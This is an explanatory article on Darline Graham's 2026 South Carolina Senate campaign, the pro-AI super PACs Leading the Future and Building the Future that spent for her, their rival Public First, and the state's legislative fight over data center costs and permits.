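# Darline Graham's 2026 South Carolina Senate campaign and the AI industry's spending for her

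## The vacant seat and the candidates

On November 3, 2026, South Carolina elected Annie Andrews, a Democratic pediatrician, to the US Senate over the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, by 51.1% to 46.6%. The governor had appointed Graham in July after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham, who had held the seat since 2003, and President Donald Trump urged her to run for a full six-year term. Two political committees linked to Leading the Future, the country's largest pro-AI political network, spent $4.8 million to help her. Her opponents called her "Data Center Darline".

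Both committees were super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs spend most of their money on independent expenditures, such as television ads, mail and phone calls that openly support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. They report these expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes federal campaign finance reports. A candidate can therefore benefit from millions of dollars that never pass through her own accounts. The nickname referred to data centers, which house computer servers, including those that train and run AI, and use large amounts of electricity and often water.

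### A safe seat falls vacant

Democrats had not won a US Senate election in South Carolina since 1998, according to Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026). Trump carried the state by 12 percentage points in 2020 and by 18 in 2024. Republicans had supermajorities in both chambers of the legislature and held all but one of the state's US House seats. Voters had elected only two people to the vacant Senate seat since 1956, Strom Thurmond and Lindsey Graham, according to Ballotpedia's *Primary runoff will determine Lindsey Graham's (R) replacement on August 25* (2026). Even in the 2020 race, which Kinnard and Collins' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother* (2026) describes as the most expensive in the state's history, Lindsey Graham won by 10 points.

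In 2026 he was seeking a fifth term. He won the Republican primary on June 9 with 56.8% of the vote against five challengers. Mark Lynch, an appliance repair executive, came closest with 28.9%. The senator died suddenly on July 11, aged 71, of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery leading from the heart.

Lindsey Graham's death left his Senate seat empty and the Republican Party without a nominee for the November election. Under state law, the governor could appoint someone to serve the rest of the term, which runs until January 3, 2027, and the party would choose a new nominee through a special primary. *Gov. McMaster Appoints Darline Graham to the U.S. Senate* (2026), an announcement published by the South Carolina Governor's Office on July 13, explained both procedures and named Darline Graham as the appointee. Governor Henry McMaster had asked Lindsey Graham's "little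 sister" to finish her brother's work.

McMaster chose Darline Graham within two days. Trump recommended her on social media hours before McMaster's announcement, calling the idea "a fabulous tribute to Lindsey". The state's other senator, Tim Scott, gave his blessing and stood beside her at the press conference, according to Michigan Public's *Darline Graham, the sister of Lindsey Graham, is sworn in* (2026). She took the oath on July 14 and became the first woman to represent South Carolina in the Senate.

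At that point she looked like a caretaker. She promised to work hard "over the next several months", and PBS cited an unnamed person familiar with McMaster's thinking who said the governor had never contemplated that she would run for the seat. Trump had suggested that he might back Russell Fry, a congressman from the state's northeast, but he changed his preference after an Oval Office meeting with Graham. In a July 17 Truth Social post, which Axios (2026) reprinted, he said he had asked her to enter the special primary and promised his "Complete and Total Endorsement" if she did. Three days later she told the Fox News host Sean Hannity, "I'm in." By her own admission she was a reluctant candidate, according to ABC News' *South Carolina Senate race gets unexpectedly close after Lindsey Graham's sister Darline* (2026).

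### Graham and Andrews

Graham, who was 62, came from the town of Central and had spent nearly 30 years in public service, much of it helping people with disabilities find work. She had a bachelor's degree from the College of Charleston and a master's in rehabilitation counseling. She worked at Clemson University and at the state departments for employment and for vocational rehabilitation before becoming commissioner of the South Carolina Commission for the Blind in 2019. She had never run for office. Voters who knew of her at all knew her from her brother's life story, which the Associated Press retold when McMaster appointed her. Their mother died in 1976 and their father fifteen months later, when she was 13 and her brother was 22. He became her legal guardian and later, as an Air Force lawyer, adopted her so that she would receive his military benefits. She told part of that story in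 one of his 2014 campaign advertisements. Some news reports used her married name, Darline Graham Nordone.

Andrews, who was 45, grew up in Indianapolis, trained as a doctor in Cincinnati and moved to South Carolina in 2009. She worked for 14 years at the children's hospital of the Medical University of South Carolina in Charleston and was a professor of pediatrics at the university. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she joined the gun safety group Moms Demand Action and began researching how to prevent firearm injuries in children. In 2022 she ran as the Democratic nominee for the US House in the state's 1st district and lost to Republican Nancy Mace, 56.5% to 42.5%. She left the hospital the next year, and by mid-2025 she was working part-time at a children's hospital in Washington while living in Charleston. She entered the Senate race in May 2025, saying she decided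 to run because Trump had appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. On June 9, 2026, she won the Democratic primary with 61.5% of the vote against Brandon Brown, a former college administrator, and Kyle Freeman, a logistics professional.

When Lindsey Graham died, Andrews had been campaigning for more than a year. Her general election plan centered on ousting a long-serving incumbent, and she had to rework it for an opponent whose political positions nobody knew.

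Kasie Whitener, a Libertarian who had led her party's state committee, and Mark Hackett of the Constitution Party were also on the November ballot. Together they took about 2% of the vote.

### Three weeks to a nomination

The special Republican primary took place on August 11, one month after Lindsey Graham's death. The calendar in the South Carolina State Election Commission's *U.S. Senate Special Republican Party Filing & Primary* (2026) shows that voter registration closed on July 12, the day after he died. Candidates could file from July 21 to July 28, and early voting began on August 5. South Carolina has no party registration and normally lets voters choose either party's primary. The Commission treated this one as a continuation of the June primary, however, and anyone who had voted in the Democratic primary in June could not vote in it.

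Several better-known Republicans stayed out, among them former governor Nikki Haley and, after some days of public interest, Mace. The party disqualified three people who had filed. One of them, Danny Ford II, the son of a former Clemson football coach, sued and won, and election officials added him to the ballot on August 4, one day before early voting. That made ten candidates. Besides Graham, four of them mattered:

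- Ralph Norman, a congressman since 2017 and a former property developer, belonged to the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of the chamber's most conservative members. He had just finished third in the Republican primary for governor.
- Fry, the congressman Trump had earlier considered backing, represented the area around Myrtle Beach.
- Mark Sanford, a former governor and congressman, campaigned against the national debt.
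- Lynch, the runner-up from June, ran again.

Graham campaigned on loyalty to Trump, her brother's memory and the cost of living. She told voters that her brother had been the expert on the federal budget and that she was an expert on the family budget, according to Michigan Public's *In South Carolina, Sen. Darline Graham advances to a GOP special primary* (2026). In the same remarks, she said that national security mattered but that she would give more attention to family struggles. She took part in a televised debate on August 3 and skipped another the next night.

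In an Emerson College poll of July 14 and 15, when Graham was newly appointed and had not declared any plans, 6% of likely Republican primary voters picked her from a list of possible candidates. Two weeks later, after Trump had endorsed her and the field had settled, Emerson had her at 19%, three points behind Norman, while two other polls from the same days put her first. Trump's support probably explains much of the increase, but she had also become a candidate and several rivals were no longer on the list.

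She came first in the August 11 primary but fell well short of a majority. South Carolina holds a runoff between the top two candidates when no one wins a majority in a primary, and this runoff was the state's first for a US Senate seat since 2004.

| Candidate | August 11 primary | August 25 runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | 32.8% | 52.4% |
| Ralph Norman | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| Russell Fry | 19.7% | – |
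| Mark Sanford | 14.9% | – |
| Mark Lynch | 5.9% | – |
| Five others | 2.1% | – |

The other five candidates were Ford, the attorney Duke Buckner, the retired Air Force officer Glenda Gail Parker, the biochemical engineer Samuel Shepherd and a former mayor of Myrtle Beach, Mark McBride. Adcox reports in *Graham, Norman advance to runoff in special GOP Senate primary* that turnout was just over 11% of registered voters. Norman led in ten counties in the Upstate, the state's northwest, Fry led in his own district, and Graham led everywhere else.

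### The runoff

Trump had his own reasons to want Norman beaten. Norman had endorsed Haley over Trump for the 2024 presidential nomination. He had also at first refused to vote for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main law of Trump's second term, because he thought it included too much spending. Graham used that refusal against him. Norman replied that he had opposed Trump only when Trump was not conservative enough on spending.

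In the two weeks between the votes, Trump called South Carolina officials to seek their support for Graham. Fry endorsed her on August 14, and McMaster held a press conference to stress his support. Sanford, Lynch and Haley backed Norman. On August 21, Trump spoke to several thousand people at a rally in Myrtle Beach, in Horry County, where Graham had finished second to Fry in the first round. Michigan Public's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm doing this to honor Lindsey. That's why I'm here."

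MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump and his allies, had stayed out of most of that year's Republican primaries, but the day before the runoff it paid nearly $830,000 for phone calls and text messages urging people to vote for Graham. Groups aligned with Haley spent more than $700,000 supporting Norman, who also spent over $1 million of his own money in the final week.

Graham and Norman met on August 18 at the opera house in Newberry for the only runoff debate. Greta Van Susteren, a journalist and one of the moderators, asked Graham whether Taiwan and the South China Sea were national security issues for the United States and, if so, why. Svitek reported in *Sen. Darline Graham admits in debate* that Graham asked to hear the question again. She then mentioned her brother's 33 years in the Air Force and her father's time in the Army, and said she was no polished politician. She said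 "national security is not my thing" and that she was "not that informed" on the subject. Some in the audience booed. Norman, who got the same question, called Taiwan "a definite ally" and said a six-year Senate term was no place for on-the-job training.

Reporters gave her another chance to answer the question afterwards. She declined, saying that South Carolinians worried more about their pocketbooks than about the South China Sea (Kinnard and Junkroski, 2026, *Sen. Darline Graham avoids giving direct answer to national security question*). She also pointed out that she had called China a threat many times that evening. This matched what she had been telling voters since July. But she was asking for the seat in her brother's name, and foreign policy had been his life's work in the Senate. He had led a delegation to Taiwan as recently as 2022.

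It is unclear how much the answer hurt Graham in the runoff. A poll by the Trafalgar Group, a Republican firm, had the two candidates tied at 48% in the last three days of the campaign, but there is no earlier runoff poll to compare it with. Mike Sellers, a Rock Hill voter whom Kinnard and Collins interviewed, chose Norman partly because Graham's experience "wasn't really cutting it for me". Others liked her inexperience. Ray Saldi, 60, told Michigan Public that her familiar name and near-blank record had drawn him in, and that the endorsements had not decided his vote.

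Graham won on August 25 by about 18,000 votes out of nearly 369,000. Turnout rose by some 33,000 from the first round, but she seems to have had less appeal than Norman beyond her original supporters. She gained roughly 84,000 votes and he gained roughly 93,000, even though Fry, the third-place finisher, and most of the state's Republican leadership had come to support her. She won because she had led by 27,000 votes in the first round. It was still a considerable result for a first-time candidate five weeks into politics, and a good one for Trump, whose choices had lost prominent races in Florida, Georgia, Iowa and Minnesota that year. It is hard to see her running without his endorsement.

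Norman was gracious about the result that night, but he complained about the outside money behind Graham and said of Trump, "I never understood why he got in this race." He later endorsed her for the general election. Axios called her the odds-on favorite in that race.

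## The AI industry's super PACs before the South Carolina race

AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025, eleven months before Graham joined the Senate, to help elect candidates who favored light regulation of AI and to defeat those who wanted strict rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed its first backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Before the launch, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, held talks with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. The group said it also aimed to answer AI "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect the technology to end in catastrophe.

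### The donors and the committees

Four people gave nearly all the money that the lead committee reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm, each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in their own names in September 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in writer Molly White's tracker of tech money in elections, lists $500,000 from Conway as the next largest individual gift.

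Leading the Future took in $50.3 million between August 15 and December 31, 2025, and had $39.3 million left at the end of the year, according to its FEC report. News reports had said it had around $100 million at launch, which was more than it actually held. The next spring, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By then, a second round of gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz had brought the lead committee's receipts to only about $75 million.

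Build American AI, a nonprofit that the network started in the fall of 2025 to run ads about AI policy, probably accounts for much of the gap. It had about $50 million on hand in August 2026. As a 501(c)(4), it does not have to disclose its donors, and it may run ads that name candidates. According to NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual tax form that includes its total income. Nobody outside the network can therefore check the $140 million figure.

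Leading the Future does most of its campaigning through two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It sent each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. American Mission, which later spent for Graham, has reported only one gift from outside the network, $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises.

The network has an arm for each party, so it can tailor its ads to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom American Mission supported, a "MAGA warrior".

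The makers of such ads are harder to identify than their funders. The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. It alleged that the two committees used these companies to conceal who finally received the money (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

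### The Fairshake model

The network's founders openly modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two groups share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake collected a very large sum in the 2024 elections, used it to punish candidates who supported regulation the industry disliked, and gave generously to allies and possible allies in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who lost his seat after Fairshake spent about $40 million against him.

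An industry using this method does not need to win many races. If a few prominent critics lose, other politicians may decide that a technical bill is not worth the trouble. A fund this large is also a threat before anyone spends it, which may be why Leading the Future announced its totals so early.

The method suited crypto partly because few voters had strong views about crypto regulation, so a candidate whom Fairshake attacked could rarely win votes by talking about it. More voters had strong views about AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area. It also counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, including money from donors on both sides of the regulation fight. A candidate whom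 an AI super PAC attacked could tell voters who was paying for the ads and expect some of them to care.

### One national rulebook

The network's main goal was federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Such a law could override, for example, New York's RAISE Act, a version of which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If Congress preempted state AI safety laws, these New York requirements would no longer apply, whether or not Congress replaced them with similar ones.

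Leading the Future and its allies argue that AI products are the same in every state, that developers should not have to satisfy up to fifty different sets of rules, and that delay would help China. A company the size of OpenAI can pay lawyers to handle differing state laws, but a start-up may not be able to. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in this argument because it invests in start-ups, but the cost of complying with many laws at once is real.

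Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not written the national rules meant to replace them. They argue that if Congress preempted state laws before debating safeguards, there would likely be no safeguards for some years. Many would accept a single national standard if it were strong enough. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has said it supports a federal framework but opposes overriding state laws without one. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a federal law would contain and whether states should wait for it.

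In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, with Lindsey Graham in the majority. That December, Trump issued an executive order calling for a federal framework that would override existing state protections and telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that Build American AI applauded the order. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the industry still needed Congress to act. Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws when Darline Graham took her seat in July 2026, and every new senator was a possible vote for one.

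### Public First

Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future a few months after that group was founded. Public First supports stronger AI safeguards. It is structured much like Leading the Future, with a super PAC for each party and an associated nonprofit, Public First Action.

Anthropic has been the nonprofit's most important backer. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million, and the company has given millions more. Reuters reported one donation of $20 million on July 22, 2026, eight days after Graham took her oath. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The money can still help the nonprofit's election work indirectly, because the nonprofit can spend it on staff, research and issue ads and ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

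Both networks have described themselves in flattering terms. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that Public First Action presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Build American AI spent about half a million dollars on a mailing list, built mostly through paid ads, and called the people on it a grassroots movement. Carson called the list "vaporware".

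### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks directly opposed each other only once before the summer of 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former tech worker who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. He was the natural first target for Leading the Future, which was built on the Fairshake model, and the network attacked him through Think Big. Nearly all the money the network spent against candidates in the 2026 elections was spent against Bores.

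The attacks made Bores famous and led groups linked to Anthropic to spend heavily in support of him. By March, Leading the Future had paid for $1.95 million in ads against him, and Public First had spent about $600,000 for him. Public First Action then released a poll with Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, and claimed that the attacks had backfired, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A one-point lead in a poll released by his supporters is weak evidence, but Bores did become one of the front-runners.

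Lasher won on June 23 with 39.1% to Bores's 35%. He had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, and he too had campaigned on AI safety.

Estimates of the total spending vary by several million dollars. Everyone agrees on the money against Bores, which came to between $8.1 million and $8.2 million. The disagreement is over the money for him:

- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's spending at roughly $13 million. This fits the $21.3 million that Sledge found in FEC records for the two networks together.
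- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for Public First, which would make the total about $23 million.
- AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* has $19.26 million for Bores and $27.41 million in all, also from FEC data.

The highest figure covers "PACs linked to Anthropic", which seems to be a wider group than Public First's own committees. The better estimate for the contest between the two networks is $21 million to $23 million. Even the lower figure is 42% of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the year's primaries.

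Bores had more AI money behind him than against him by every count, and he still lost, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future's ads with his defeat. He was also running against a candidate Nadler had endorsed, in a district where many voters knew and liked Nadler. Lasher had taken a similar line on AI, so the result was not a rejection of AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that future candidates would not necessarily be frightened away from AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had an interest in seeing it that way, but his rise in the race supports the claim.

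Leading the Future could still claim that the person who wrote a state AI law had been kept out of Congress. Public First had failed to get the victory it wanted. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Public First had hoped to show it could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. By late June, the groups that favored more regulation had outspent their opponents nationwide, by nearly $28 million to $22 million.

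After the New York primary, Leading the Future attacked no other candidate on a similar scale, and in the general election it mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Sledge suggests that the primary may have forced the industry to draw less attention to itself. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers and AI products nobody had asked for. Both explanations could be true. An unpopular network has good reason to avoid races in which its opponents can talk about it, and New York had shown how much use opponents could make of its ads.

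Public First turned towards Republicans. On July 17, less than four weeks after Bores lost the primary, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). It may have planned the project before his loss. Either way, it needed some Republican support to stop preemption, because Republicans controlled the White House and had written the ban on state AI laws.

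### Building the Future

Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after the transfers to its two arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Build American AI announced Building the Future, the second super PAC that would spend for Graham, on August 31, 2026, six days after she won the Republican runoff. The nonprofit said the new committee would support state and federal candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not, but was concentrating for the moment on issues rather than particular races.

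The committee began running ads in mid-October, and Graham is the only candidate it has spent money on. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists it as part of the Leading the Future network and shows that it had raised nothing by September 30, so its early filings do not identify a donor. Citation Needed says it has the same core backers as the other committees. That is likely, given who launched it, but the public may never be able to trace the money to individuals. If Build American AI paid for the ads, the committee would have to name the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit could keep its own donors secret.

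Building the Future also had a narrower purpose than the older committees. It was set up to help candidates who supported data centers. Build American AI launched it alongside a campaign to defend data center construction that began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit did not ask states to approve every project. In Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), it cited Texas as one of its models, although Governor Greg Abbott had just paused new grid approvals pending an audit. Abbott also wanted data center companies to pay for the infrastructure they needed, and Build American AI said this was the right balance.

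## South Carolina's data center dispute and the candidates' positions on AI

South Carolina politicians had been arguing about data centers for half a year before Graham joined the Senate. The state's Department of Commerce keeps no formal count but estimated that South Carolina had 20 to 30, compared with roughly 200 in Georgia and 600 in Virginia, according to WRHI's *SC Senate Committee Advances First Major Data Center Regulation Bill*. The argument was mostly about data centers that had not yet been built. Utility executives had told state senators in 2025 that they were building for a future in which data centers accounted for 65% to 70% of new energy needs, the Charleston City Paper reported.

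### Who pays for the power

By the newspaper's estimate, one large data center uses as much electricity as a city of 125,000 people and as much water as a town about half that size. To power it, a utility may have to build power plants, transmission lines and substations. The Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, decides which customers pay for them. Paying off a new natural gas plant takes about 40 years, according to SC Policy Council's *A trio of data center bills filed in the Senate*. Someone still has to pay for the plant if the data center closes after two years or never opens.

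Eddy Moore, an analyst at the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, thought this was a real danger because power companies had no experience forecasting demand from data centers. He told the City Paper that the expected growth was "highly speculative". Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility, already required long contracts that covered the cost of new generation, and Moore wanted the other utilities to do the same. He also wanted binding financial guarantees, since a contract is worth little if the company that signed it goes bankrupt.

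In 2025 McMaster signed a law to speed up energy projects, most notably a gas plant at Canadys. The House had removed language from the bill that would have protected other customers from the cost of serving data centers.

By January 2026, few people openly defended making households pay for data centers' power and infrastructure. Trump, a strong supporter of the AI industry, wrote on January 12 that the companies building data centers must "pay their own way". A winter poll by the SC Policy Council, a right-leaning research group, found that nearly 80% of the state's voters wanted data centers to generate their own power or pay for their own infrastructure. The Council was campaigning for such rules, and few people would tell a pollster that they wanted to pay these costs themselves. Both people who wanted no data centers and people who would welcome them on fair terms could have given the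 same answer. The City Paper reported that polls showed support for data centers falling sharply in the state.

Central Electric Power Cooperative, which supplies power to the state's electric cooperatives, did not wait for a law before announcing a special rate for data centers of more than 20 megawatts. Those customers would have to sign contracts for at least 15 years, pay in advance for grid upgrades, put down cash deposits and cut their power use during shortages. The rate did not apply to customers of Dominion Energy or Duke Energy, the large private utilities.

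At a York County Council meeting on April 6, residents asked for a moratorium on data centers and complained about noise, water use and a development by the company QTS near Rock Hill. Marion County signed a nondisclosure agreement with a data center company, and some residents concluded that officials were bringing the project in secretly. Colleton County considered a data center campus in a rural development zone. The county contains part of the ACE Basin, one of the largest undeveloped estuaries on the Atlantic coast, and farmers there worried about their land and water. Joseph Von Nessen, an economist at the University of South Carolina, told the City Paper that data centers bring in property tax but create few jobs, so they might suit some counties but not others.

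### The bills in the legislature

Tom Davis, a Republican state senator from Beaufort, introduced the main bill, the Data Center Development Act (S.867), on January 29. It had nine co-sponsors from both parties. Davis wanted the state to be able to compete for AI business while protecting its grid, water and sensitive land.

S.867 would require every new data center to get a permit from a new state office before opening. The office would have 60 days to review a facility of 1 to 10 megawatts, 90 days for one of 11 to 50 megawatts and 120 days for anything larger. It would check the site's water supply, wastewater capacity and roads, and set limits on water use, noise, light and vibration. Operators would have to set money aside for dismantling their buildings. Operators that chose abandoned or polluted industrial sites could get a tax credit for a quarter of the cleanup costs, up to $5 million,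 and another for 2% of their investment, up to $10 million.

The cost rules mattered most to households. The Public Service Commission could approve a data center's electricity rates only if the operator paid for the infrastructure that served it. AARP's *What South Carolina's Data Center Bill Could Mean for Utility Customers* (2026) pointed out that much would depend on how regulators interpreted "reasonable infrastructure costs" and "directly attributable". The cost of a substation built for one data center is easy to assign, but it is harder to divide the cost of a power plant that serves both data centers and homes, and a utility could argue that it needed some of the plant's capacity anyway.

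Accounts differed on how much power the bill left to counties. WRHI and the SC Policy Council's first analysis both described the state permit as overriding the counties' main authority over data centers. But the Policy Council's later article, *S.C. Senate waters down data center reform* (2026), said counties could still add their own rules and reject projects through zoning. If the later article is right, a developer would have needed both state and county approval, and York County residents who opposed a project could still have tried to block it through the county.

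S.867 had several competitors:

- S.784, from the Republican majority leader, Shane Massey, would have required data centers of more than 100 megawatts to sign 15-year contracts and post collateral. It would also have ended their tax exemptions on equipment and electricity.
- S.902 closely resembled S.867 but gave the permits to the Public Service Commission. The Policy Council objected to a clause that let the commission approve a data center if it judged the effect on other customers "justified", because this could cancel the protections in the rest of the bill.
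- The Data Center Responsibility Act, from the Republican representative April Cromer, was probably the toughest. Data centers would have had to generate all their energy on site, take no surface water or groundwater, and employ at least one person for every 1,000 feet of floor space.

Two House bills would also have paused new projects. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 5286* (2026), or H.5286, would have barred state and local bodies from giving final approval or incentives to new data centers until January 1, 2028, though officials could still have accepted and worked on applications. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 5526* (2026), or H.5526, would have applied only to data centers with a peak demand of at least five megawatts, but it would have barred officials from even accepting applications until the legislature created "a comprehensive oversight and approval process".

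The Senate's agriculture and natural resources committee approved S.867 on April 28. The legislature was due to adjourn on May 14, and the bill still had to pass the full Senate and then the House. Committee members conceded that it was unlikely to reach the governor that year, and it appears to have gone no further. Neither moratorium seems to have passed. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session, supporters would have to refile any unfinished bill in 2027.

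Senators did add some smaller measures to their version of the state budget. One required large data centers to report their water use by January 31, 2027, and another ordered a study of their tax exemptions. A third suspended a set of economic development incentives, which senators said on the floor were worth about $250,000. An attempt to suspend the sales tax exemptions failed. During that debate, an incorrect figure of $828 million in lost sales tax circulated on the Senate floor, and the Policy Council repeated it before correcting it to $828,288.

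Republicans led much of this effort, and data centers also came up in the party's primary for governor. Candidate Josh Kimbrell co-sponsored S.867. Mace, another candidate, said at a debate that residents should not pay "a single dime" of data centers' energy costs (WFAE, 2026). When the panel at a later debate asked whether the state should pause construction, businessman Rom Reddy answered, "I support no data centers. Period" (ArcaMax). Republicans who voted in June, six weeks before Graham entered the race, had therefore heard months of criticism of data centers from politicians in their own party.

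### Graham's answer on August 3

The five leading Republicans debated at the WIS-TV studio in Columbia eight days before the special primary. *SC GOP Special Election Debate (August 3rd, Columbia) Analysis and Response*, a blog post by Libertarian nominee Kasie Whitener, summarizes the fourth question, in which the moderator asked how South Carolina could encourage businesses that use a lot of energy while keeping water and electricity affordable for residents. Each candidate had 45 seconds to answer.

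In the debate, Graham said, "I think we need to build data centers here," and that tech companies should build the power plants to supply them so that ordinary people's utility costs would not go up. "We have to remain competitive against China," she said. "That's just a fact." Mark Powell (2026), who covered the debate for the South Carolina news site FITSNews, called this "full-throated support" and listed data centers among the few subjects on which the candidates disagreed.

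Her view that tech companies should pay their own way was conventional. Trump had asked them to do so, every serious bill in the legislature had the same aim, and nearly four in five voters agreed. She stood out because she began by saying that the state needed data centers and, in the remarks Powell quoted, did not address communities that did not want one. Fry, answering the same question, said data centers "aren't meant for every community" and that nobody should force one on a place that objected.

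Graham skipped the next night's debate in Mount Pleasant, citing possible Senate votes, and Fry used her absence to sharpen the contrast between them. According to Powell's *U.S. Senate Contenders Make Their Closing Pitches in Final GOP Debate* (2026), he said she had called for "unfettered data centers" without local control or local buy-in. This was partly unfair, since she had said that the companies should supply their own power. He may have had better grounds on local control. According to Whitener's summary, both Graham and Fry agreed with Trump that states needed to get on board with data centers, and both presented them as a national effort. The Andrews campaign later quoted two more Graham lines, "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers", citing C-SPAN's recording of a Republican primary debate. The second sounds like a reply to someone pressing her for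 more.

Her proposal that tech companies build the power plants also had a drawback, because people near a data center would then live near a power plant too. In Spartanburg, NorthMark Strategies was already turning a former Kohler factory into a $2.8 billion computing center with its own power plant. This arrangement can keep the cost off other customers' bills, and the Policy Council considered private generation with no connection to the public grid the surest protection for them. But residents went to court, arguing that they had never had a meaningful public review. On August 27 the SC Daily Gazette reported that state regulators had ruled the project was not subject to the rules for public power plants.

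### Her record in the Senate

Graham joined the Senate less than four months before the election and built almost no record on AI. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 for AI skeptics to 5 for boosters, but it did not score Graham because she had not served long enough (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Graham's August answer would probably have put her at or above her party's average. Rouhandeh noted that many other Republicans were backing away from the issue at the time.

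While Graham was in the Senate, it took up one relevant bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill would have encouraged states to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they needed, which was close to what Graham had said she wanted. It stalled on a procedural vote in September, after Democrats said it was too weak, according to Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026). Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, cited her support for the bill when her opponent attacked her over data centers. Graham does not appear to have done the same. Doing so might not have helped her much, since Dan Cassino, a political scientist at Fairleigh Dickinson University, told Roll Call that anything incumbents said about protecting people would "ring hollow" while electricity prices were rising.

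The Andrews campaign seemed to accuse Graham of a much more damaging vote. Its website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), says she supported nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers as "one of her first acts as a Senator". The articles it links to as evidence are about the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, a year before she took her seat. She defended that law in the runoff, so it is fair to call her a supporter, but she had no vote on it.

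She took no known public position on most other AI questions, including federal preemption, safety rules for advanced AI models, the protection of children and the effect of AI on jobs.

Darline Graham might have voted for preemption. At a debate on August 3, she said she was "100% behind" Trump's agenda, which included it, according to News From The States' *Is the primary job of SC's US senator to support Trump?* (2026). Her brother had voted to remove the ban on state AI laws in 2025, but she did not always agree with him. At the debate, she said she differed from him in being willing to end the filibuster, the rule under which most bills need 60 votes, to pass Trump's election bill. If the Senate dropped the rule altogether, Republicans could pass a preemption law without any Democratic votes, but they would still have to agree among themselves, which they failed to do in 2025.

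### Norman, Whitener and the others

Norman's position was closer to the mood of the legislature than Graham's was. According to Whitener, Norman said on August 3 that data centers should be a local decision and that operators should pay for their energy and explain their water use. He blamed energy monopolies for high prices and saw nuclear power as the future. Sanford largely agreed with him on local decisions and costs. Lynch was the only one of the five to oppose data centers, and he linked them to the spread of surveillance, including Flock's license plate cameras. None of these answers dealt with rules for AI itself.

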